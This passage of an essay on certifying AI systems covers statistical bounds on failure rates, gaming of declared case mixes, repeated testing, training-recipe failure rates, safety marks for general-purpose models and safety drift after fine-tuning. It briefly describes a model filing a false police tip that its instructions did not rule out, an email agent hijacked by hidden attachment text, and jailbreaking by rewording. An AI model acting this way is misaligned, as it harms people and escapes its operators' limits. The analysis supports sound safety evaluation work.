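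The sampling procedure can change the score even when the model stays the same. In one example, a factory paints 80 per cent of its metal parts blue and 20 per cent red, and an AI system checks them for scratches. On a simple random sample, the system can score 80 per cent by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the testers take equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80 per cent means the system judged at least 60 per cent of the red parts correctly. Both procedures are legitimate, but a buyer who doesn't know which one the testers used can't interpret the score.

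The sample also has to be new. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because knowledge of the set influences training, even if only through what the engineers know about it. Information about the test data can also leak into training by accident. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, whose developers had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training data and the data used to check the model, which had memorised features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images on one side of the split, the results were worse. By Nessler and colleagues' standard, the certification body in the change plan should replace all 4,000 of its test images for each version, not just some of them every year.

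Companies can already have their systems certified under the scheme, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the joint venture that developed it. The scheme had no accreditation in 2025, so it would not count as certification in Kuch and Kirmes's strict usage. The statistical test ends in a pass or a fail, but the same data also give a failure rate, and printing it on the certificate would take almost no extra work.

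### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of all cases, and a laboratory tests it on *n* cases drawn independently at random. Each case passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The laboratory sees no failures and wants to know how high *p* could still be. It looks for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

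(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests, so the laboratory can rule out higher rates at 95 per cent confidence. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 59 clean tests the bound is 4.95 per cent, which supports the claim "at most 5 per cent". Stricter claims soon require many more clean tests. The last column below uses the forty hospitals from the monitoring example, which together see 400 collapsed lungs a month.

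| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Clean tests needed | Time for forty hospitals to see that many cases |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 failure in 10 | 29 | 2 days |
| At most 1 in 20 | 59 | Under a week |
| At most 1 in 100 | 299 | About three weeks |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Seven and a half months |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Just over six years |

By the time the hospitals had collected the 30,000 cases for the last row, the company would have released about 25 new versions.

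The 95 per cent describes the testing method, not the chance that this particular model is good enough. A laboratory that tests many models exactly at the limit will wrongly pass as many as one in twenty of them.

Most useful models fail sometimes, and the same reasoning covers them. The laboratory finds the highest failure rate at which it would still see as few failures as it did 5 per cent of the time. If version 3.1 misses 40 of 1,000 collapsed lungs drawn at random, that bound is 5.2 per cent, the figure on the certificate above. The model would have flagged 960, 10 more than the change plan's 95 per cent minimum, but a model that really misses 5 per cent would do at least that well about one time in twelve. To support "at most 5 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence, version 3.1 would have had to flag at least 962.

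The gap is wider in small samples. Version 3.1 missed 12 of the 200 collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, which is 6 per cent, but the laboratory could claim only that it misses no more than 9.6 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example with a minimum accuracy of 90 per cent. Getting 94 of 100 cases right does not show that a system exceeds the minimum, but getting 188 of 200 right does. Both scores are 94 per cent, so a certificate that prints only the score makes a small test look as good as a large one.

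### Rates that no test can reach

Some systems must fail so rarely that nobody could ever run enough tests to measure their failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument about software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. They start from the usual requirement for such systems, a probability of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for ten hours, a single copy of the system would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

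Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by extrapolating. They test a program, fix the fault behind each failure, and plot how the failure rate falls. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, removing a few faults cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

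The other hope was redundancy, where three teams write the program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system fails rarely enough. Similarly, if a hospital buys two triage models as a safeguard and both companies trained on the same public X-rays, the models may well miss the same patients.

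Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that gets inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing would be enough. The triage model seems to fit this exception only in part. A computer can score a month's X-rays in an afternoon, but someone also has to know the right answer for each one, and confirmed cases of collapsed lung accumulate no faster than patients develop the condition.

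Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that we can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of the international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems highly recommends statistical testing at the most demanding safety level, even though another part recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

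A modest claim may be enough for a model that only reorders a queue. For a model that sends patients home with nobody checking, the certification body could truthfully print "at most 1 failure in 1,000" even though that use requires at most 1 in 10 million. Stating the rate reveals this shortfall, which a plain pass would hide.

### The parts of a conformance claim

A failure rate means little without the conditions it was measured under, and the companies that state those conditions have an interest in what they are. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) lists the eight parts a complete "conformance claim" would contain and describes how each party might cheat.

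| Part of the claim | How it might read for a triage model |
|---|---|
| Configuration | This version with these settings, identified by a hash |
| Declared mix of uses | Half of the collapsed lungs in patients X-rayed standing up, half in patients lying down |
| Failure threshold | Misses fewer than 5 per cent |
| Certification error | At most a 2.5 per cent chance of certifying a model that misses 5 per cent or more |
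| Monitoring error | At most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm while the certificate runs |
| Horizon | The next 50,000 X-rays |
| Fallback | Radiologists read X-rays in order of arrival |
| Permitted actions | The model may reorder the queue but not remove anything from it |

The claim lapses and the fallback takes over when the horizon ends, somebody changes the configuration, or the monitor raises an alarm. With these thresholds, a model may fail at most 11 of 400 test cases.

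The declared mix gives the developer an easy way to cheat. Collapsed lungs are harder to see when the patient is lying down. Suppose a model misses 2 per cent of them in standing patients and 12 per cent in patients lying down. If half the hospital's cases are in patients lying down, the model misses 7 per cent overall and has less than one chance in a thousand of passing the test. But if the developer declares that 90 per cent of patients stand, the laboratory draws its sample accordingly and the expected miss rate falls to 3 per cent. The same model then passes almost half the time, without anyone falsifying a result.

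DeVadoss's proposed remedy is a financial penalty. Once the system is in use, the authority compares the declared mix with the actual one and charges the company in proportion to the square of the difference. Declaring 90 per cent when the truth is 50 therefore costs 64 times as much as declaring 55. But the company's gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero, so exaggerating slightly will usually still pay. The penalty therefore limits how much failure a company can hide, but does not ensure that its declaration is accurate.

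In his simulations, companies that faced no penalty obtained certificates for 46 per cent of the systems that should have failed, compared with 0.2 per cent when they declared the mix truthfully. A penalty weight ten times the value of the certificate reduced the figure to 0.2 per cent. All five of the paper's studies use simulated companies and failure rates, with no real AI system or auditor, so they show how large the effects are under his assumptions, not how real companies behave.

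### Drawing the sample from live cases

An auditor could test the system on the patients it is used on instead of relying on the declared mix. The auditor randomly selects in advance which of the next 50,000 X-rays to evaluate, then publishes the list in encrypted form before any are ranked. This hides the selection from everyone else and stops the auditor from changing it later. The model ranks all the X-rays as usual. Independent radiologists then judge the selected ones, and the auditor reveals the list so that anyone can check it.

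The company cannot prepare for the chosen live cases, and they contain no signs of a test for a model to detect. The results can also help assess the certification body. If it certified a miss rate of 3 per cent and the rate on live cases is 7 per cent, its accreditation body should ask why.

This only works if the company has no influence over the radiologists' judgements. It also requires a system that is already running, so it cannot support a certificate before the first release. The hospital could avoid this problem by running the new version in the background until the auditor has enough cases.

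The company and the hospital should also report how often they use the fallback. If the hospital switches the model off, the model has no failures, so an authority that counts only those failures would record an improvement even if patients with collapsed lungs now wait longer.

### Testing again until something passes

Every test has some chance of passing a model that should fail, and the chance of at least one wrong pass grows with each test. Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that if each test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an inadequate model, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 9.75 per cent over two tests and 14.3 per cent over three. If the triage company submitted twelve inadequate versions over three years, the chance that at least one got a certificate would be 46 per cent. That certificate would be marked "95 per cent confidence", which is accurate for the one test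 but misleading about the series.

The certification body therefore has to decide how to divide its total tolerance for error among successive attempts at certification. deVadoss compares three policies for a system that leaves and re-enters certification 24 times. Starting afresh each time, which he describes as the usual practice, wrongly certified at least one system in 23 per cent of the simulated sequences. Halving the permitted error at each attempt cut this to 1 per cent, but only 21 per cent of the acceptable systems were certified, and almost none were in the later attempts.

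Under the remaining policy, each pass restores part of the budget. It certified 92 per cent of the acceptable systems. A third of the sequences included at least one wrong certificate, but wrong certificates stayed a small share of the total. A certification body that cares how many of its certificates are sound might choose this policy, but a hospital with one triage model would probably prefer the stricter guarantee.

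The stricter guarantee looks worse in these simulations than it needs to, because every test had 400 cases. A certification body could use larger tests. Under the halving policy, a claim of "at most 5 per cent" takes 72 cases without a failure at the first attempt, and each further attempt adds only 13 or 14, reaching 194 at the tenth. A model that sometimes fails needs more cases, but the company could still come back every quarter.

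### What a guarantee for a small group costs

An overall failure rate can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. In one of deVadoss's examples, such a group makes up 1 per cent of cases. The system fails on 15 per cent of those cases and 2 per cent of the rest, so the overall rate is 2.13 per cent, well under the 5 per cent threshold. A test with 400 cases certifies the system 85 per cent of the time, but it includes only about four members of the group, too few to estimate the group's failure rate.

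To certify the group separately and give an acceptable system a good chance of passing, the auditor needs 312 cases from the group. Only one patient in a hundred belongs to it, so an auditor who draws cases at random from all patients needs 31,200.

The laboratory can avoid most of this work if it can identify the group's members before testing. Hospital records usually show who has a pacemaker, so the laboratory could sample 312 of those patients directly. It cannot do this for a group that nobody has recorded, such as very thin patients at a hospital that doesn't weigh people in the emergency department. The laboratory should then state on the certificate that the rate is an average over all patients and that it did not measure the rate for any smaller group.

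### Certifying the training recipe

So far a failure has meant a wrong answer by one model. Training can also fail, in that the same procedure sometimes produces a bad model. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose measuring how often this happens. They define a "recipe" as everything except chance that determines the outcome of training, including the base model, data, software and settings. Each run of a recipe starts from different random numbers and gives a different model.

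The failure rate matters to the twenty hospitals that fine-tune the triage model on their own images. If the procedure fails one time in five, about four of them will get a bad model, even if the company's own copy is excellent.

Developers rarely publish how often their training runs fail. Choi and colleagues surveyed the model cards (public descriptions) of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face. None gave a failure rate for training, and only three reported results from more than one run. Two said that the published model was the best of three attempts, so its results don't show how a typical run turns out.

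They then trained models to spot false answers produced by AI, running each of 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. A run failed if the model scored below 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. One recipe averaged 0.88, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, some with scores close to guessing. Most of its runs scored about 0.97, and hardly any scored near the average. Of the 27 recipes that averaged at least 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

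Choi and colleagues want developers to publish a "recipe card" that states the bar, the number of runs, the number that failed and an upper bound on the failure rate. They calculate the bound as they do for individual cases, so 59 runs without a failure support "at most 5 per cent of runs fail" at 95 per cent confidence. Developers have to fix the bar and the number of runs in advance and count every run, including any they discard.

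The result applies only to the data in the recipe. One recipe never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but the same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. A card from the triage company would therefore not cover a children's hospital that trains on its own images. The hospital, or the company on its behalf, would have to run the procedure repeatedly on those images and write a new card.

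This takes little time for small models. The 59 runs took about seven minutes for the smallest model and 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion parameters. Nobody will train one of the largest language models from scratch 59 times to fill in a card, though fine-tuning one on a modest dataset that many times might be affordable. A certification body would be wise to repeat a few runs itself, because the developer writes the card and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer left out failures.

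Choi and colleagues warn readers not to treat a card as a safety certificate. The card shows how often a run fails to meet one threshold on one set of test data, and it does not cover harms that the threshold leaves out. But as part of a change control plan, it would show a hospital how often to expect that a quarterly update will have to be held back.

### When the patients change

A critic can object that a rate measured in May describes only May's patients. If the hospital across town closes its emergency department, the mix of patients changes and the printed rate is wrong, even if everyone was honest.

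The error has a limit if the model performs as before within each group. deVadoss shows that the overall failure rate can then change by at most the share of cases that shifted between groups, multiplied by the gap between the best and worst groups' failure rates. For the model that misses 2 per cent of collapsed lungs in standing patients and 12 per cent in patients lying down, that gap is ten percentage points. If the share lying down rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the miss rate can rise by at most 30 per cent of the gap, or three points. Here it rises by the full three points, from 7 to 10 per cent.

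The certificate could therefore print the failure rate for each patient group next to the average. A hospital where most emergency patients arrive on stretchers could use those rates to work out its own, without a new test. The laboratory would need a large enough sample from each group, which is a good reason to report only a few groups that matter.

This doesn't help with cases that belong to none of the groups, such as images from a new type of X-ray machine. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest monitoring the inputs and, when they change, testing the model on recent cases with known answers. Many changes are harmless, so an alarm should prompt a test before anyone withdraws the certificate.

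Using the system can also change the mix of cases it receives. If the triage model works well in the emergency department, doctors on the wards may start sending it X-rays of patients too ill to stand. The mix the company declared, though accurate at the time, would then be wrong. deVadoss leaves this problem open, and under his scheme the company would pay a penalty for it. A short validity period limits how long the outdated declaration stands, and a certification body could waive the penalty for a company that reports the change promptly.

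### When people disagree about what a failure is

A missed collapsed lung is a clear failure, because a radiologist can later confirm that it was there. Suppose the company adds a language model that writes a short note explaining each ranking. Everyone will call it a failure if the note names the wrong lung. But if the note omits an operation the patient had last year, one radiologist may think the omission is dangerous while another may prefer the shorter note. Until they agree on whether such omissions are failures, nobody can count the failures and apply the formula.

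The certification body can limit its claim to errors that people agree on, such as "the note names the wrong lung in at most 1 per cent of cases". Such a claim is honest and easy to test, but it leaves out most of the ways a note could be wrong. The body can also have several radiologists judge the same notes against written criteria and publish how often they disagreed.

The radiologists' mistakes also affect the measured failure rate. If they overlook one bad note in five, finding no fault in 59 notes supports only the claim that the failure rate is at most 6.2 per cent, not 5 per cent. If they wrongly reject one good note in a hundred, no test can show that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, however many notes they read.

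General chat assistants are even harder to certify. Nessler and colleagues think testers can measure how an assistant responds to typical opening questions, for example how often it gets a fact wrong, and that this use could be certified. The measured rate no longer applies after the opening question, because a user who dislikes the answer can reword the question, add a story or ask what somebody else would have said until the assistant produces what he wants. A random sample of ordinary questions cannot predict whether this search will succeed. An assistant could fail on fewer than one typical question in a thousand and still give dangerous instructions to anyone who spends an evening trying to get them.

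## The case against a safety mark for general-purpose models

People can use a general-purpose model for almost any task, from tutoring children to operating other software. Sceptics think a safety mark on such a model would mislead buyers even if no user could get around its refusals by rewording a request. They argue that the danger depends mostly on who is using the model, what it has permission to do and what the user wants from it.

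### Why safety may not belong to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known version of this argument, *AI safety is not a model property*, in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Their first example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to click a link, as many honest emails do. The phishing email is criminal because of the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To reliably prevent the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

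Disinformation works similarly. Someone who wants to frighten people away from a vaccine can ask a model for an accurate summary of a true news story, then add the misleading framing himself. In both cases the attacker withholds the context the model would need in order to refuse.

Suppose a laboratory asks a model for 500 marketing emails and 500 phishing emails, and words the requests as a competent criminal would. The two sets of requests could be identical, in which case the laboratory couldn't say which ones the model should have refused, and so couldn't score the model's responses.

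Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than their title suggests. They write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They accept that studying the model makes sense when people rely on it for legal or medical advice. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Their argument hardly applies to the hospital's triage model, whose failures are wrong answers that a laboratory can count.

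A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. For example, a developer could leave papers on making viruses more infectious out of the training data, and every product built on the model would start without that knowledge. A model's inability to do something tends to carry over from one use to another, more so than its refusals, which depend more on how somebody asks. So a laboratory could honestly say of a bare model, "Our specialists spent six weeks trying to get it to design a pathogen, and it could not." That finding would be useful even though a customer might remove the limitation by fine-tuning the model or connecting it to a library of virology papers.

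Such findings become rarer as models improve. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could cite joint work in which they had found that openly released models added little risk in cybersecurity. In July 2026 Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that frontier models had already created problems for cybersecurity and that nuclear and biological threats might soon follow. The phishing argument still holds because it doesn't depend on models being weak. But as a model's abilities grow, they matter more in every setting, which makes it harder to look only at the setting.

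### A scope with no intended use

A certificate's scope has to specify a use, and a general-purpose model has no specific use. If the certification body writes "answering questions and carrying out tasks", the scope excludes nothing. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by requiring conformity assessment for high-risk systems, which it identifies largely by their intended purpose. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, with extra ones for models that pose systemic risks, but no general duty to have an outside body test the model.

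Without a specified use, the laboratory also has no basis for choosing a test sample or a pass threshold. For the triage model, it could draw X-rays at random from two hundred hospitals because everyone knew what the model was for. Radiologists might agree that 95 per cent is good enough for ordering a queue, but nobody could name one acceptable error rate for both writing poems and recommending drug doses.

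Some safety tests don't depend on a model's intended use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather. People who study frontier models mostly work "upstream", on dangers that don't depend on any one application, such as a model that gives instructions for making bombs or evades human control. An upstream tester doesn't need to know whether the customer is a hospital or a bank, because neither wants a model that does these things. Her results support a claim about a short list of dangers, but not the much broader claim that the model is safe.

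### One model with two sets of permissions

In *Safe, as They See It*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) compares an assistant that drafts an email for someone to review with an agent that may send the email, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both can run on the same model. He argues that a single approval for both would hide the decision that created the exposure.

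Suppose the hospital uses a language model to answer 200 emails a day from patients about appointments, and one reply in 200 gives a wrong date. If a secretary reads every draft and catches nine mistakes out of ten, one wrong date reaches a patient every ten days. If the hospital lets the model send its replies unchecked, one reaches a patient every day. A laboratory that tested the model alone would report the same error rate in both cases.

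Letting the model send messages also creates new kinds of failure. Somebody could hide an instruction in an attachment, in white text on a white page, to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address. If a drafting assistant followed it, the result would be a strange draft, which the secretary would delete. An agent that sends messages itself could leak fifty patients' messages. A mark on the model would look the same on both products, although the hospital's decision to remove the secretary from the process accounts for most of the difference in risk.

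### Objections that reach every mark

The objections about use and permissions apply only to a mark on the bare model, so a certificate that names one configuration and one job largely avoids them. Two other objections apply to narrower certificates too.

One argument against a safety mark is that the science is too young. *We have no Science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, draws on an expert consensus report that lists a very limited understanding of AI among the factors that amplify its risks. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) objects that many policy proposals fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* goes furthest and dismisses alignment, the effort to guide AI by human values, as a buzzword.

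If the *Scientific American* essay is right, nobody can promise that a model will always behave well, but an honest mark doesn't promise that. A more modest objection, that nobody knows how to convert test scores into behavior in use, is harder to answer. UL's engineers could run a switch through 6,000 operations and know roughly how many years of use that represented. Nobody can do the same with a score on a deception test to estimate how much deception to expect in an office. The objection also applies to a mark for a single configuration if nobody can measure the property being certified. It has little force when the test counts the collapsed lungs a system misses.

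When a science is young, there is more reason to delay the label than the tests. Merrill's engineers had been testing products for twelve years when UL started its label service, so they had time to learn how products fail before they let manufacturers advertise the results. Baden's boiler inspectors also worked for years without binding common standards, and they prevented accidents without awarding a safety mark.

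The other objection is that a mark can lend a product credibility it has not earned. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, made a similar complaint about that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park. It argued that world leaders had lent the event their legitimacy and that the discussion increasingly looked like "safety washing". Similarly, a TÜV mark on a chatbot carries the trust that TÜV's engineers earned by testing lifts and boilers, whether or not anyone has learned to test chatbots equally well.

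Narayanan and Kapoor add a reason to expect demand for such a mark. They think people treat safety as a property of models partly because it would be convenient if it were one. A developer could establish that its model was safe, release it, and accept liability only if the guarantee failed. After an accident, a developer with a mark could point to it and blame the customer. The maker of any product could do this, but the temptation is greatest when responsibility is unclear, as it is for a model with thousands of uses.

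### What TÜV-Verband and Hassabis would test

On 21 September 2026 TÜV-Verband called for mandatory tests of frontier models before developers may put them on the market. Public authorities or publicly commissioned independent organisations could run the tests. *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper by the association and TÜV AI.Lab, also calls for independent tests, along with an internationally binding safety framework.

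According to *Frontier-KI*, a summary in the trade magazine *manage it*, the white paper proposes evaluating a model during development, before release and in use. Testers would consider the model's abilities together with its safeguards and the real conditions of use. For AI in factories, vehicles or energy supply, organisations that already know those industries would contribute their expertise.

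A sceptic could accept most of that, but before release there are no real conditions of use to examine. The first finding can therefore cover only the model and its safeguards, and a later one would have to cover each important use. The TÜV companies would be well placed to sell the second kind of assessment, and they have lobbied on the subject. TÜV Rheinland's *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, lists clear rules on testing general-purpose AI among the association's aims. Their commercial interest is a good reason to let somebody else decide which uses need a test, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

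In his July text, Hassabis proposes beginning with the model, which an American standards body would assess. The body would be funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, like the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported the period as at least 30 days, which would suit testers better, since "up to" allows a developer to submit a model the day before release. Once the assessment had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States.

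A pass would mean the model had met the body's requirements on cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Testers could also look for deception and attempts to get around guardrails, and check practices such as watermarking AI-generated images. The assessment would not cover whether the model should answer a hospital's email.

ABC Color's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reports that Hassabis went further at a summit in Dublin on 14 October, arguing for an international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely. According to Brinsa, he also wanted certification to keep pace with the technology and to be in proportion to the risks "as we see it". Brinsa worries about the word "we", because whoever it refers to decides which evidence justifies a release.

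Changing the tests as the technology advances also complicates the certificate. Hassabis suggested in July that the body might update its tests every quarter and retire those that had become too easy. Models that passed in January and July would then have met different requirements, and the first could still be on sale a year later, after four updates. His proposal sets no expiry date for a pass, so a certificate based on it would at least have to name the version of the tests used.

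Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige. A company would earn it by building a model that scores high enough on benchmarks to need the assessment. The title would therefore indicate a possible hazard, but companies could use it in advertisements, and customers could easily take it for an endorsement.

A critic in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* points out that the proposal seems to focus on public release, while much of the risk comes from developers using models internally. TÜV's tests would start earlier, during development, but a developer could still use an untested model internally between tests.

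Other heads of AI companies want different bodies to decide. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with the power to block a release from the first day, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum that certifies countries. An agency that chooses not to block a model has found no sufficient reason to stop it, which is weaker than finding it safe. Someone who rejects every safety mark for general-purpose models can therefore still support mandatory tests before release. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want outsiders to lead such testing, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

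### Certifying the permissions

Brinsa would attach approval to a documented combination of a model, the actions it may take and the controls around it. If someone gave the agent access to a live database, the assessor would have to check the evidence again. The approval would also reopen if a supposedly isolated agent turned out to have internet access, even if the model hadn't changed. For the hospital's email, this would mean two certificates for one model.

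| | Drafting assistant | Sending agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The email it is answering | The whole inbox, including attachments |
| What it can do | Write a draft | Send replies about appointments |
| Control outside the model | A secretary reads every draft | The mail server accepts only addresses in patients' files, and at most 50 emails an hour |
| Main test | How often a draft contains a wrong fact | How often a sent email does, and whether hidden text in attachments can redirect the agent |
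| What requires a new assessment | The secretary stops reading the drafts | Someone adds a tool, a list of recipients or access to medical records |

The controls have to work whatever the model does. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover gives the extreme case of a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so it hardly matters how clever the model inside is. The mail server's address check works in the same way, and an instruction to the model not to write to strangers would be much weaker. A list of permitted actions is also safer than a list of forbidden ones. In 2026 an Anthropic model filed a false tip with a police department about a killing, under instructions that ruled out several actions but did not mention submitting forms.

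A system with ten optional permissions has 1,024 combinations of them, so nobody will test them all. The certification body could test the system with every permission switched on and let customers switch some off. That is usually safe, but an agent that can no longer look up a patient's appointment may guess the date, so the certificate should name the permissions that have to stay on.

Permissions are least informative when they are broad. An agent that may write and run its own programs on an internet-connected computer can do almost anything, so a certificate that lists "run code" as a permitted action describes hardly any limit. Permissions also don't prevent the misuse in the phishing example, because the criminal needs only the drafting assistant, the safer of the two products, and is the one who reviews the draft. A certificate for a configuration should therefore also specify who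 may use it. A hospital can restrict the assistant to its own secretaries, but the developer of a public chatbot doesn't know who is using it, so the argument about misuse still applies to public chatbots even after the certification body has listed every permission.

### Test reports and marks for single properties

A laboratory could instead publish its findings without awarding a mark, which is close to what BSI does for adapted language models. It might report that a model wrote a working attack on 14 of 40 test networks and gave wrong answers to questions about drug doses 3 per cent of the time. A bank and a hospital could each read the part that concerns them. Defenders would learn what to prepare for, which is the use Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, although the public version would have to leave out how the attacks worked.

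The drawback of a report without a verdict is that somebody still has to decide whether the model is safe enough. A large bank can employ people to read such a report, but a small clinic can't, and may end up relying on the sentence the vendor chose to quote. A regulator that controls releases also needs a yes or a no. Reports without a verdict suit specialists best, and also suit the present state of the science.

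The remaining compromise is a mark for one property. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants AI systems to have "safety brakes" that let people shut them off or slow them down, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). A laboratory could test such a brake by stopping an agent partway through 299 randomly chosen tasks. If the agent stopped within two seconds every time, the certification body could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the brake fails in at most one in 100 tasks of that kind. The brake is part of the system around the model, so the mark would have to go on that system. An image watermark is closer to a property of the model, though someone who downloads the model may be able to remove the watermark.

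Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Computers do carry safety marks, but these cover electric shock and fire, and nobody takes the mark on a laptop charger to mean that the laptop can't be used for fraud. Buyers who see the word "safety" on an AI agent, however, will probably think the mark covers everything the agent might do, so a mark that covers only the mechanism that stops it should have a name such as "stops on command".

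## Whether test results survive an update

Suppose an agent earned the mark "stops on command" by stopping in all 299 trials. A week later its developer updates the model inside it, and nobody has tried to stop the new version. The five views differ on how much the 299 trials show about the new version. People who certify single versions would want new trials. People who approve change plans expect the result to hold as long as the update stays within the plan, and people who certify organisations trust the developer to have repeated the trials. Who is right depends largely on how much changing one part of a system's behaviour affects the rest.

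Researchers have studied this mostly in language models. Their findings apply only partly to the triage model, which has far fewer ways to fail.

### Two findings from 2023

Before releasing a language model, developers give it safety or alignment training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave well in other ways. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that customers could accidentally make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on harmless, widely used datasets, though harmful data had a larger effect.

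In the same year, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which no customer had modified, and found large changes on several tasks. The result shows how much a model can change in three months, but it isn't evidence of a hidden change, because OpenAI had labelled the versions as different. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more worrying case from this year, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

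Chen, Zaharia and Zou also reported how often a version disagreed with itself when they repeated a question: 2.8 per cent of the time in one case and 7.0 per cent in the other. Anyone who measures change between versions needs a figure like this. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of drift:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with request *x*, such as answering it, declining or passing it to a person. If a new version treats 50 of 1,000 requests differently, the drift is 5 per cent. If the old version, run again on the same requests, treats 28 differently, more than half of that drift could be noise. The measure also misses an answer whose drug dose changes from right to wrong, because both versions answered the question. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring the answers too, and testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set.

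### Medical models before and after fine-tuning

Several studies compare medical language models with the general models they came from. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tests two medical versions of a larger Llama model, including UltraMedical. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) scores medical versions of two Qwen models on conversations in Japanese.

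| Model before fine-tuning | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical exam questions answered correctly | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (UltraMedical) | Unsafe responses, lower is safer | 1.6 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (another medical version) | Unsafe responses, lower is safer | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety score, higher is safer | 5.60 | 4.50 |
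| Qwen3-32B | Safety score, higher is safer | 6.40 | 4.85 |

A hospital that retested the first model only on medical knowledge would have noticed almost no change. Of the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one became slightly less safe and the other became dangerous, so "the customer may fine-tune on medical data" would be far too loose a limit for a change plan.

But another study found the opposite for UltraMedical. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it came from, while three other medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, had become less safe. The two studies may have used different versions of UltraMedical. They also used different questions, which can be enough to reverse a result.

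In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, including school mathematics and yes-or-no reading questions, and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as when they started, one of the others was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

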